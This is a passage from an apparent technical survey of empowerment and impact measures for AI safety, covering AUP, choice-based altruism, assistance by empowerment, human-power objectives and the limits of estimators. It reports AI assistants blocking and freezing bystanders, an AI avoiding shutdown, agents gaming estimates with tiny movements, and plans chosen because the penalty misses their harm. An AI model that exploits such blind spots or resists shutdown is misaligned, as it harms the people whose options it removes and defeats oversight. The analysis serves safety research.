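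for v above zero, and E = 0 for v = 0. As v rises from 0 to 1, E rises from 0 to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Since v can be arbitrarily close to either end, no algorithm can guarantee any error below half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits.

The environment needs only three more states than the automaton, one for each displayed bit and one for a failed submission. With Rote's 15-state automata, the environment has 18 states and eight actions.

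A failed submission must be final for the upper bound to hold. If the agent could start again after each failure, an acceptance probability of 0.005 would be enough to display a bit with probability 0.993 after 1,000 attempts. Retrying does not cause this problem in the intercom channel, because a success there does not stay on display after the person leaves the hall.

The result also holds for agents that can react to their sensors, because reacting never helps. The sensor shows "nothing" until the submission, and no action matters afterwards. In the eight-clause environment, by contrast, empowerment was low only because the agent had to commit to its actions without seeing its sensor readings.

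### No computable horizon is long enough

For any fixed n, a program can still compute empowerment to any accuracy when the state is hidden. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did this by carrying the agent's belief forward through each sequence of n actions, without using the readings along the way, and then running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as usual.

In environments with the submitted bit, empowerment never falls as the horizon n grows, so a program can approach the unlimited-horizon value from below. But no algorithm can calculate, for every such environment, a horizon at which the empowerment is within 0.4 bits of that value, because it would solve the halting problem, as with the reachability value. Counting the states, which worked for Majumdar's delayed channels, does not work here.

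The designer of an impact penalty therefore has no general rule for choosing the horizon. In the automaton for the five-step run, a successful submission becomes likely only after about a trillion steps. If an AI system disabled the two submit actions, a penalty with a horizon of a million steps might show almost no loss. A designer may be right to ignore this loss, but has to justify doing so from knowledge of the person and the environment, because no calculation can show in general that longer horizons add nothing.

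An algorithm can find a sufficient horizon if the environment gradually forgets its past. Boche and colleagues consider channels in which the effect of the starting state disappears over time, whatever the inputs are. For a channel with |S| states, the capacity C then satisfies

L_N − log₂|S|/N ≤ C ≤ U_N + log₂|S|/N

L_N and U_N are both the highest information rate over N steps, but L_N assumes the worst starting state for the chosen inputs and U_N assumes the best. The two bounds converge, so a program can increase N until they are close enough. With 16 states, the correction term falls to 0.01 bits per step at N = 400, although enumerating all input sequences of that length would be infeasible.

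The same idea works for empowerment. Suppose that after L steps, the probabilities of the hidden states depend almost entirely on the last L actions rather than on the starting state. The reading then does too, and a longer horizon hardly changes the empowerment. A program can find such an L by comparing every pair of starting states under every sequence of L actions. However, an environment in which a door can stay locked forever does not meet this condition, because whether the door was locked at the start always matters. The condition therefore excludes environments with the permanent losses that an impact penalty is mainly supposed to prevent.

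## Measuring one agent's effect on another agent's options

When the AI system locked the office door, the person's loss of options was easy to compute, partly because the calculation ignored what the AI would do next and assumed that the person could find every open route.

### What a second agent adds

The loss from an action a can be written as

loss(a) = V(after doing nothing; π_AI, π_P) − V(after a; π_AI, π_P)

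Here V is some measure of the person's options, π_AI is the AI's later policy, and π_P is a model of how the person acts. V depends on both policies. For example, a locked door barely reduces the person's options if the AI will open it on request, and an open door adds little to them if the AI shuts it whenever the person comes near.

The model of the person has to include what they know. Suppose the door has a six-digit code, and the AI changes it without telling the person. Some sequence of keys still opens the door, so the number of reachable rooms stays the same. But a person who tries one code every ten seconds would need 58 days on average to find the new one.

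The two policies can also depend on each other. The AI chooses actions partly for their effect on the person's options, those options depend on what the AI will do, and the person may plan around the AI. If π_P is a fixed rule and the AI can see the state, the person can be treated as part of the environment, and the AI's problem is an ordinary MDP. Most proposals either fix the person's behaviour in this way or leave the person out of the formula.

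### The acting agent's own goals as a stand-in

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures what the AI itself can attain and uses this as a proxy for what humanity can attain. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, describes measuring the latter as "pretty complicated". The idealised version of AUP covers every computable utility function, and no program could go through them all.

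Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this into a working algorithm with a short list of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_N. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total of Rᵢ that the AI can obtain after taking action a in state s. The AI then maximises its task reward minus

λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains count as well as losses, because an AI that avoids being shut down gains the ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, and the designers want to penalise that.

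Relative reachability is the special case that uses one auxiliary reward for each state and counts only losses. Using fewer auxiliary rewards greatly reduces the computation. In a world with a million explicitly listed states and ten actions, 30 auxiliary rewards require 300 million Q-values, while one reward per state requires 10 trillion. Turner and colleagues found that, in small grid worlds, five reward functions that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1 were enough to prevent side effects. They take this as evidence that the abilities to reach different goals rise and fall together.

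The proxy works less well when the AI can easily undo something that the person can't. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the door is unlocked, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in the experiments. Q is 250 if the AI does nothing, and about 249 if it locks the door but could unlock it one step later. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for locking the door is then 0.0027, compared with 0.67 for locking it permanently. The penalty is just as small if the AI never unlocks the door, because the formula measures what the AI could do. Keeping the door locked adds no further penalty, because from the next step on, doing nothing also leaves it locked.

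*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists further limits. The AI has to compute an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary reward, the method doesn't determine the right λ, and it gives no guarantee on how often the AI will violate a safety target.

### Counting somebody else's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, measure the other agent's options directly. A helper earns reward for the choices open to a second agent, the leader, whose goals it doesn't know. They define three measures:

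- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader may be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy, in bits, of the leader's state after n steps. It never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice, and a program can estimate it by sampling.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads with certainty to a different state.

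All three measures use the leader's own policy. For n steps, the helper also conditions on its own actions, because otherwise it could raise the score by moving at random.

The measures that are easier to compute miss some losses. Suppose the person in the office picks each of the eight actions equally often. Locking the door lowers their one-step entropic choice from 1.06 bits to 0.54. Their immediate choice stays at 3 bits because they still pick among eight actions, even though seven of them now leave the person in the office. Entropic choice also includes randomness the person doesn't control, so a trapdoor that dropped them into a random room would give them 3 bits.

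In one test, a leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper learned to stand on the switch. In another test, the apple lay in a dead end. With a short horizon, the helper blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few choices. Like Krakovna's sandwich example, this shows that protecting a person's options can prevent the person from using them.

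For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues switched to immediate choice because estimating the n-step distribution took too much computation. In a foraging game where two agents must cooperate, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a random one. A helper trained on this measure did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.

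The leader was trained first and its policy was then frozen, which removes the circular dependence. According to the paper, training could not start from an expert leader because the leader's best policy depends on the helper's policy, which does not yet exist. A frozen leader cannot learn to rely on the helper or to work around it.

In *Be Considerate* (2021), the designer lists sets of states from which other agents could start particular activities and assigns each set a probability. The AI earns extra reward for finishing in those states. This takes little computation, but someone has to know in advance which activities matter.

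### Assistance by empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's reward. In the paper's grid world, the assistant can move boxes that hem in a simulated person. The program estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, assuming that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell.

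When four boxes surrounded the person, this assistant always got them to their goal, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two candidates needed 2.57 steps when the true goal was one of them, but succeeded only 55% of the time when it was not. It sometimes put a box on the true goal.

The count covers the final positions of the boxes as well as the person's, so it mixes the assistant's options with the person's. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this explains the erratic results in their own tests of the method, where the assistant opened the door with a horizon of three steps but not with one or twelve.

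Even this much sampling was too slow for a study in which 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, so Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the craft's final position over ten random trajectories. The success rate rose from 17% to 33%. When the weight on this term was too high, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two equally likely outcomes at −10 and 10 have a variance of 100, while 21 spread evenly from −10 to 10 have a variance of about 37.

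In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), an assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leaves the rest to the person. It estimates which passages involve little choice from a language model's probabilities.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build the person's behaviour into the measure. They give each person a set of possible goals, where a goal g is a set of states. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal the person really has, but it has a model of how they would act if they had each one. The capability C(s; g) is 1 if state s is in g. Otherwise it is 0 if s is a final state, and

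C(s; g) = γ · E[C(s′; g)]

if it is not. Here s′ is the next state, the average E assumes that the person pursues g, and γ is a discount just below 1. The person's power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s; g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones. With the eight rooms as goals and no discounting, the person's power is 3 bits when the door is open and 1 bit when it is locked. With the worn key that works 90% of the time, it is log₂(2 + 6 · 0.9²), or 2.78 bits. The measure also reflects the changed door code, as long as the person is modelled as typing the old one.

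For several people, the powers combine into

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

where h runs over the people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last bit of power cannot be made up by any increase in the power of one other person who also started with 1 bit. A further formula combines P over time into a long-term value L, and the AI favours actions that lead to a higher L.

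The AI's policy depends on L, L depends on C, and C depends on the AI's policy. Heitzig and Potham break this circular dependence by assuming that the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the model of the person does not depend on the AI's policy. People may still react to what the AI has already done, because the state can record it. Under these assumptions, a program can work backwards from the final states. Once it has L for every possible next state, it computes the AI's action probabilities, then C for each goal, then I, P and L for the current state. L has a simple recursion for only one value of its uncertainty-aversion parameter.

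Each goal takes one pass through the transitions. If every state is a goal, a world with a million states and ten transitions from each takes 10¹³ steps for one person, as many as a separate search from every state. Heitzig and Potham also give a variant for tree-shaped worlds that needs no sum over goals. Adding a clock to the state removes cycles, such as those created by doors that can open and close again, but multiplies the number of states by the horizon. Heitzig and Potham leave algorithms for large worlds to a later paper.

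The result is only as accurate as the model of the person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, warns that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking". For example, an AI that overestimates how well people cope with locked doors would underestimate the harm of locking them.

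### Bystanders

An assistant that protects one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. To measure the bystander's loss, Yang and colleagues added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode with an assistant that acts at random, then subtracted the same sum with the trained assistant. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, for assistants trained on two objectives.

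| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had trained the assistants to obstruct the bystander, but some stayed on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage and stood in it. Those that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this was because its movements acted as noise in the assistant's task. The other assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander because they assumed it moves at random when they computed the user's empowerment.

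The choice of baseline affects these figures. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. This counts as a loss because the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes frees the bystander. With "do nothing" as the baseline, the loss would be zero.

The estimator also only roughly approximates the defined quantity. It fixes a person's first action, moves everyone at random for the other two steps, and measures how much the final position reveals about the first action. The estimate therefore reflects what the assistant has already done to the grid, but not what the assistant is about to do, such as block a doorway.

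Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as their number grows.

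### A gate in the person's path

A difference is not always easier to compute than the two quantities in it, even though whatever they have in common cancels out. The gate that depends on a formula is one example.

Suppose a person is about to set v bits and then k free bits, and every combination leads to a different end state. They have v + k bits of options, or 120 bits if v = 20 and k = 100. Before they start, the AI can install the gate at the end of the path, which sends them to the sink unless the v bits satisfy a certain formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, only the sink remains reachable, and the person loses all 120 bits. If at least one setting satisfies it, at least 2¹⁰⁰ end states remain, and the person loses at most 20 bits.

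If the AI may reduce the person's options by at most 50 bits, it may install the gate exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A computer can quickly check all the settings of 20 variables, but the construction works for any number of variables. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 free bits, the loss is either 6,000 bits or at most 1,000. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which, or always estimate the loss to within 40% of the person's original bits. Even deciding whether there is any loss is hard, because it means deciding whether some setting makes the formula false.

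Replacing the count with a few goals doesn't make the computation easier, because the single goal "be past the gate" is attainable only if the formula is satisfiable. Using a simple model of the person doesn't make it easier either. If each end state is a goal in Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who just sets every bit to the value the goal specifies can reach every end state that the gate allows. The person's power is then again the logarithm of the count, apart from a constant for discounting.

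When the state is hidden, the AI could put one of Condon and Lipton's coin-tossing automata in front of an exit that the person could otherwise reach with certainty. The person's loss in reachability value is then below 0.01 if a given two-counter machine halts and at least 0.995 if it does not, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts.

The common part sometimes cancels. Suppose the gate is already in place, and the AI locks the office door in an unrelated part of the building. The person's total number of options is the number of end states the gate allows, multiplied by the number of rooms they can reach. Locking the door divides this total by four. Because the measure is a logarithm, the loss is 2 bits whatever the formula is. Relative reachability subtracts the counts themselves, so its penalty still depends on how many end states the gate allows.

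### When both agents have to plan

A designer might fix neither policy and ask how likely the person is to get out if the person and the AI both act as well as possible. If both see the full state, they can be treated as a single agent that chooses pairs of actions, and the problem is still an ordinary MDP for a world whose states are listed explicitly. The problem becomes much harder if each sees something different.

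Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The theorem concerns listed environments, agents that share one reward, and horizons shorter than the number of states. The problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and Bernstein and colleagues expect solving it to take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

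The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover a huge square grid with tiles of a few types, under rules that restrict which types may be neighbours and fix the type in the first corner. In the corresponding environment, coin tosses pick two cells, one bit at a time. The first agent sees only the first cell's position, and the second agent sees only the second's. Each then names a tile for its cell. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same cell, break the rule for neighbouring cells, or put the wrong tile in the corner.

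Because each agent sees only one position, the two agents can avoid every loss only if they both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. An agent that saw both positions could just choose a suitable pair of tiles. For a grid with 2⁵⁰ cells on each side, picking the positions takes 200 steps, but the agents' policies have to cover 2¹⁰⁰ cells. The environment stays small because it stores only how the two positions are related.

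This result does not apply to the measures described above, because they all fix the person's policy or leave it out. If the person follows a known rule with limited memory, the AI faces a POMDP at worst. For short horizons, that lowers the complexity from NEXP to PSPACE. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the gap between these two classes to the lack of a common belief, and notes that the gap disappears if a channel makes all observations public.

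A more limited channel may not help. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class it studied, presumably because the worst cases include problems where sending a message reduces the reward too much to be worthwhile. It also identified some classes that can be solved in polynomial time, among problems where the agents pursue specific goals and neither agent's actions or observations affect the other's. A person and an AI who share a building will often get in each other's way, so this condition may rarely hold where an impact penalty is needed.

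If the person and the AI have different goals, their joint behaviour is a game. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone, is hard even for a one-step game given as a table. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, and no fast method for solving it is known. A game may also have several equilibria that leave the person with different options, so the designer would have to specify which one to use.

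### Does the measure need to be exact?

The gate is less contrived than it looks, because a combination lock is a gate with one satisfying setting, and combination locks are common. A safety measure only has to work in the situations that arise, but those can include such locks. Simple methods have worked in other situations. Five random rewards were enough in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, and Du and colleagues' rough substitute for empowerment helped real people.

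The estimates from these experiments do badly on the 120-bit example. Within three steps, the person has eight possible outcomes with or without the gate, so an estimate with a three-step horizon shows no loss. A sample of 1,000 random trajectories gives an estimate of about 10 bits without the gate. If only one of the roughly one million settings opens the gate, there is a 99.9% chance that every sampled trajectory ends in the sink, and the estimate falls to zero. The estimated loss is therefore about 10 bits whether or not the gate can be opened. An AI that relied on this sampling estimate would be overly cautious, treating a harmless gate like a fatal one.

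The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the gate is already there, the person knows the combination, and the AI bricks up the doorway behind it. Random trajectories almost never get through the gate, so the estimate is zero before and after, and the AI receives no penalty even though the person has lost 100 bits of options. Simulating a person who knows the combination would reveal the loss, which is a strong argument for including a model of what people know.

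Such errors matter more often when the AI searches through more plans. An AI that compares thousands of plans under a penalty will tend to favour those whose harm the estimate misses. The assistants in Yang and colleagues' grids learned to block and freeze bystanders because their objective did not penalise this.

The designer could instead forbid any action unless the AI can prove that the loss is small. For the gate, one satisfying setting of the formula is enough proof, because a checker can confirm in a single pass that at least 100 bits remain. An AI that cannot solve the formula cannot install the gate, so the hardness of the problem protects the person. But the AI must also refrain from harmless actions when it cannot find a proof, and with hidden states the proof may be a plan with a trillion steps. A satisfying setting also shows only that a way through the gate exists, so the AI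 would have to tell the person the combination to leave them with those 100 bits in practice.

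## Estimates used in place of exact values

Outside small grid worlds, researchers almost always estimate empowerment, because an estimate can take seconds in cases where the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would take years. Anyone using an estimate in an impact measure also needs to know how far off it may be, and whether it may be too high or too low.

### Sampling action sequences and searching a tree

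In 2014, Salge and colleagues estimated the 15-step empowerment of an agent in a small block world similar to Minecraft. Their program simulated 1,000 random action sequences, out of more than 10¹⁶ possible ones, and took the logarithm of the number of different positions where the agent ended up.

In a deterministic world the estimate is never too high, because the agent really can reach every position that the program finds. It can be far too low. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), then m samples find on average

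|S| − Σₛ (1 − p(s))ᵐ

of the |S| reachable states. Salge and colleagues compared ten equally likely states with a case in which one state has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. With 50 samples, the formula gives 9.9 states in the even case and 4.6 in the uneven one. The estimates are then 3.31 and 2.19 bits, although the true value is 3.32 bits in both. A program cannot work out this shortfall from its samples, since it depends on states that the samples missed.

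Salge and colleagues saw an advantage in this bias, because an agent that favours states with many routes to them is less likely to lose access to them. They also noted that such an agent might not notice losing a distant state that few action sequences reach. That is a serious defect in an impact penalty. If actions have random results, the count can also be too high.

*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) uses a tree search to choose which action sequences to sample. The search returns more often to branches that have produced many different end states per visit. In one test, an agent stood on a small platform from which a narrow bridge led to a much larger area. The agent had 62 billion possible ten-step sequences. With at most 10,000 simulated moves, it stepped towards the bridge in 52% of trials using the best version of the search, compared with 2% using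 random sampling.

In a deterministic world, the basic search never overestimates the number of possible end states. The best version can, because it also counts states that the agent passes through on the way. Tree search also explores promising actions more thoroughly than others, so it underestimates the others more. This does little harm when picking the best action, but it is a drawback for an impact measure because it exaggerates the difference between two actions.

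### Treating the world as a linear channel

For robots, whose positions and forces vary continuously, a common approach replaces the environment with a simpler one whose capacity has a formula. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, describe the method. Near a planned sequence of T actions, the final state is approximately

x = x̄ + F · u + noise

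Here x̄ is the state to which the plan leads, u lists small changes to the T actions, and the matrix F contains the effect of each change on the final state. If the noise is Gaussian, the capacity is a sum over independent directions of movement:

Σᵢ ½ · log₂(1 + gᵢ² · pᵢ / N)

where gᵢ is how strongly the actions move the robot in direction i, N is the variance of the noise, and pᵢ is the share of a fixed power budget that the robot spends on that direction. The *water-filling* algorithm finds the best shares. With gains of 2 and 1, a noise variance of 1 and a budget of 1, it assigns 0.875 to the stronger direction and 0.125 to the weaker one, and the capacity is 1.17 bits.

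The linear formula takes far less computation than listing every action sequence. For a robot with two motors and a horizon of 100 steps, F has only 200 columns. But the error has no general bound, and the estimate can be too low or too high. If a door opens only when pushed hard, small changes to a gentle push have no effect, so the estimate is too low because it leaves out the room behind the door. The estimate may be too high for a robot standing just in front of a wall, because the formula may treat the robot as free to move through it.

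The number of bits also depends on the noise, which the designer adds to keep the capacity finite. Dividing the noise power N by four adds about one bit for every direction in which the signal is much stronger than the noise. The penalty for jamming one of a robot's joints therefore depends partly on the designer's arbitrary choice of noise level.

Earlier controllers calculated F around a plan of doing nothing, but Chung and colleagues calculate it around the plan the robot is about to carry out. In simulation, their controller got a one-legged hopper back up after a fall and kept it stable in a crouch, while the older method failed to stabilise it. These tests assessed the robot's behaviour and did not compare the estimates with exact values.

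### A lower bound from guessing

The friend in the signalling game, who sees only the outcome and guesses the plan, is also the idea behind a third kind of estimator. Let the agent choose plan a with probability p(a), and let y be the outcome. A perfect guesser would give each plan its true probability p(a | y). Suppose a neural network gives it the probability q(a | y) instead. The mutual information between plan and outcome splits into two averages:

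I = E[log₂(p(a | y) / p(a))] = E[log₂(q(a | y) / p(a))] + E[log₂(p(a | y) / q(a | y))]

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Dropping it gives

E[log₂(q(a | y) / p(a))] ≤ I ≤ empowerment

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this *variational lower bound* in 2003. If the person in the office with the door open chooses with equal probability among eight plans, each leading to a different room, the true value is 3 bits. If the network always gives the correct plan a probability of 1/2, the bound is log₂((1/2)/(1/8)) = 2 bits.

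A program can raise the bound by training a better predictor and by choosing plans that are easier to tell apart. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) does both at once. For longer horizons, its network predicts one action at a time, so the work per sample grows linearly with n rather than exponentially.

The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. It also holds only for true averages, so a network that has memorised its training samples can score above the true mutual information on those samples. If the program has learned its model of the environment from data, as Karl and colleagues' program does when the dynamics are unknown, the bound applies to the model rather than to the real environment. If the model wrongly predicts that a locked door will open, the program will overestimate a person's options.

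### What an agent could do and what it does

Much recent work avoids the maximisation in the definition of empowerment. *Potential empowerment* is the usual quantity, the most information that any choice of behaviour could convey. *Effective empowerment* is the information that a given policy actually conveys. Philippe Capdepuy drew this distinction in 2011, under slightly different names. Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, express both in terms of *skills*, which are policies that can react to the state and that each have a label z. If S₊ is the state at a random later time,

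effective empowerment of π at s = I(Z; S₊), when the agent starts in s and follows the skills in π

potential empowerment at s = the maximum of this over all π

Effective empowerment takes less computation because it doesn't require finding the few action sequences that matter, which was the hard part in the reduction from 3-SAT. In a listed environment with K skills, a program can propagate the state probabilities forward once for each skill and then compute the information directly. In a larger environment, it can run the skills and record the outcomes.

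Effective empowerment, which takes less computation, ignores options that a person has but does not use. If the person in the office always goes to the storeroom, their effective empowerment is 0 bits, and locking the door to the hall does not change it.

Ji and colleagues also prove that potential empowerment is a kind of radius. Each behaviour leads to a distribution over future states, and potential empowerment is the distance, measured as a divergence, from a central distribution to the farthest ones the agent can bring about. This helps explain why most estimators produce lower bounds. Trying a behaviour can establish a lower bound on the radius, but an upper bound has to cover every behaviour, including those the program never tried.

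They show that, in environments with finitely many states, potential empowerment guarantees a minimum benefit from adapting to a goal that the agent learns later, if the possible rewards favour no direction over another. The guarantee fails for uneven rewards and in continuous environments, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and almost no practical value. For example, a person who could set a dial to any of 2⁴⁰ distinguishable positions within one millimetre would have 40 bits of empowerment, even if only the rough setting mattered.

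### Empowered agents in large environments

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses effective empowerment to estimate potential empowerment. Its method, SEE, trains two policies. The first carries out skills, and a neural network predicts each skill from its starting state and a later state. The average score of these predictions is a variational lower bound, with skills in place of plans. The second policy learns to go to states where this estimate is high.

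They tested SEE in simulated environments and chose which features of the world counted in each.

| Environment | Features that count | What the second policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ant: a four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 features, such as position and joint angles | Walk to the centre |
| AntSoccer: the same arena with a ball | Position of the ball | Walk to the ball |
| BuilderBench: a gripper and three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Stay close to the cubes |
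| Craftax-Classic: a survival and crafting game | The agent's inventory | Gather materials and make tools |

In the first three environments, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with VIM (2015), which guesses action sequences, and LatentGCE (2021), which learns a linear-Gaussian model. Neither baseline moved the ant to the centre. LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where empowerment should be low. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for both baselines because no complete version was public. In Craftax-Classic, SEE unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, while the best earlier result for exploration without rewards was about 5.5.

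These results show that the estimates can guide behaviour in environments far too large for exact methods. They provide less evidence of the estimates' accuracy, because there are no exact values to compare them with. Several practical changes also weaken the guarantee. In the three robot environments, the default network does not meet the assumptions behind the bound, and a step that reuses old data introduces a bias, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. In Craftax-Classic, the valid bound did not produce the most interesting behaviour. An agent using a version of the score without the term that makes it a valid bound unlocked more than nine achievements, while an agent using the valid score throughout training unlocked far fewer than SEE.

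In the Ant environment, policies trained with a stricter version of the estimate learned tiny movements that the network could recognise, so the estimate rose although the robot did nothing useful. Impact measures that rely on such estimates could fail in the same way. Adding noise to the states during training reduces this problem, but the designer then has to decide how small a difference should count.

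### Estimates from recorded data

SEE has to try out its skills, which a designer may not want an AI system to do in a building with people in it. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from recorded transitions alone, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

The method uses a recursion like the one for the reachability value. The probability of being in some state at a random later time depends on the current state and on the same probability one step later. A program can therefore learn where a skill would lead by linking recorded transitions, even if no agent has carried out the whole skill. The method trains 50 skills to lead to futures that are as different as possible and computes their effective empowerment from the learned probabilities.

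In a maze, the estimate was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. It dropped sharply at the entrance to a teleporter with a random exit. In a soccer task, it rose as the robot approached the ball and fell sharply when the robot kicked the ball away. Garg and colleagues adapted four existing estimators for comparison, and none produced a similar map. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, one gave almost unlimited values, one reproduced only the rough pattern, and one failed altogether. When used as an exploration bonus, the new estimate sped up learning in five combinations of task and data and did about as well as the standard method in the others.

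Garg and colleagues judged the accuracy of the maps by eye because the true values were again unavailable. The method would give a lower bound if the probabilities were exact, but errors in the learned probabilities can raise or lower the result. Recordings also contain only what somebody has tried, so if nobody in the data used the fire escape, the estimate has little basis for counting it.

### Estimates for language models and their users

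Text adds another problem, because many different sentences can describe the same state. A program that counts each sentence as a separate state gets the probabilities wrong. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) addresses this with EELMA, a method that converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. EELMA estimates effective empowerment, here the information that an agent's next action gives about a later state, averaged over the states that the agent visits.

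The stand-in for this quantity is a difference between two scores. A network learns to pick the true later observation out of a set of random ones, once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action. Subtracting one score from the other leaves approximately

log(P(later | now, action) / P(later | now)) + residual

The residual would vanish with unlimited random alternatives and perfect training. In practice it can be positive or negative, because each score comes from a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true difference.

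Song and colleagues checked EELMA in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Estimates also rose and fell with average task performance, including in tests with websites and software tools. A high rank correlation means the method puts states in nearly the right order. An impact penalty also depends on the sizes of the differences between states, which rank correlation does not measure.

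*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a much simpler substitute for a programmer's empowerment. The information that the programmer's next piece of text gives about the future cannot exceed the entropy of that text. The method replaces this entropy with −log q, where q is the probability that a language model assigns to what the programmer wrote. The assistant learns to complete the longest passage for which −log q stays below a threshold, so it writes the predictable parts.

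On average, −log q would equal the entropy if q were the person's true probability, and it is higher if q is wrong, but a single estimate can fall below the entropy. Suppose a person picks one of two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits, while the single-sample estimate is 0.15 bits if they write the common word and 3.3 bits if they write the rare one. The estimate also gives the same weight to an unpredictable variable name as to an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm.

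It worked well enough to train a useful assistant. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred the assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same data.

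### How many samples could certify 40 bits?

A person who can set 40 light switches independently has 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, or 40 bits of options. Several of the estimators above cannot produce a value that high. A count from 1,000 sampled sequences cannot exceed 10 bits, and Garg and colleagues' 50 skills can convey at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. SEE compares each skill with 1,023 random ones, which limits its valid score to 10 bits.

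A larger network would not remove the underlying problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N independent samples of a pair, such as a plan and its outcome, and reports a lower bound on their mutual information. They require the bound to be correct with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution. For N of at least 50, the method then reports, with probability at least 0.96, no more than

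2 · ln N + 5

nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Forty bits are 27.7 nats, so a method needs at least about 86,000 samples before it can reliably report that much. At one sample per minute, collecting them would take two months. The theorem does not promise that 86,000 samples are enough.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday problem. If N samples contain no repeated outcome, the number of possible outcomes could be infinite or only a small multiple of N². The samples look the same in both cases, so a cautious method cannot give a value above roughly the logarithm of N².

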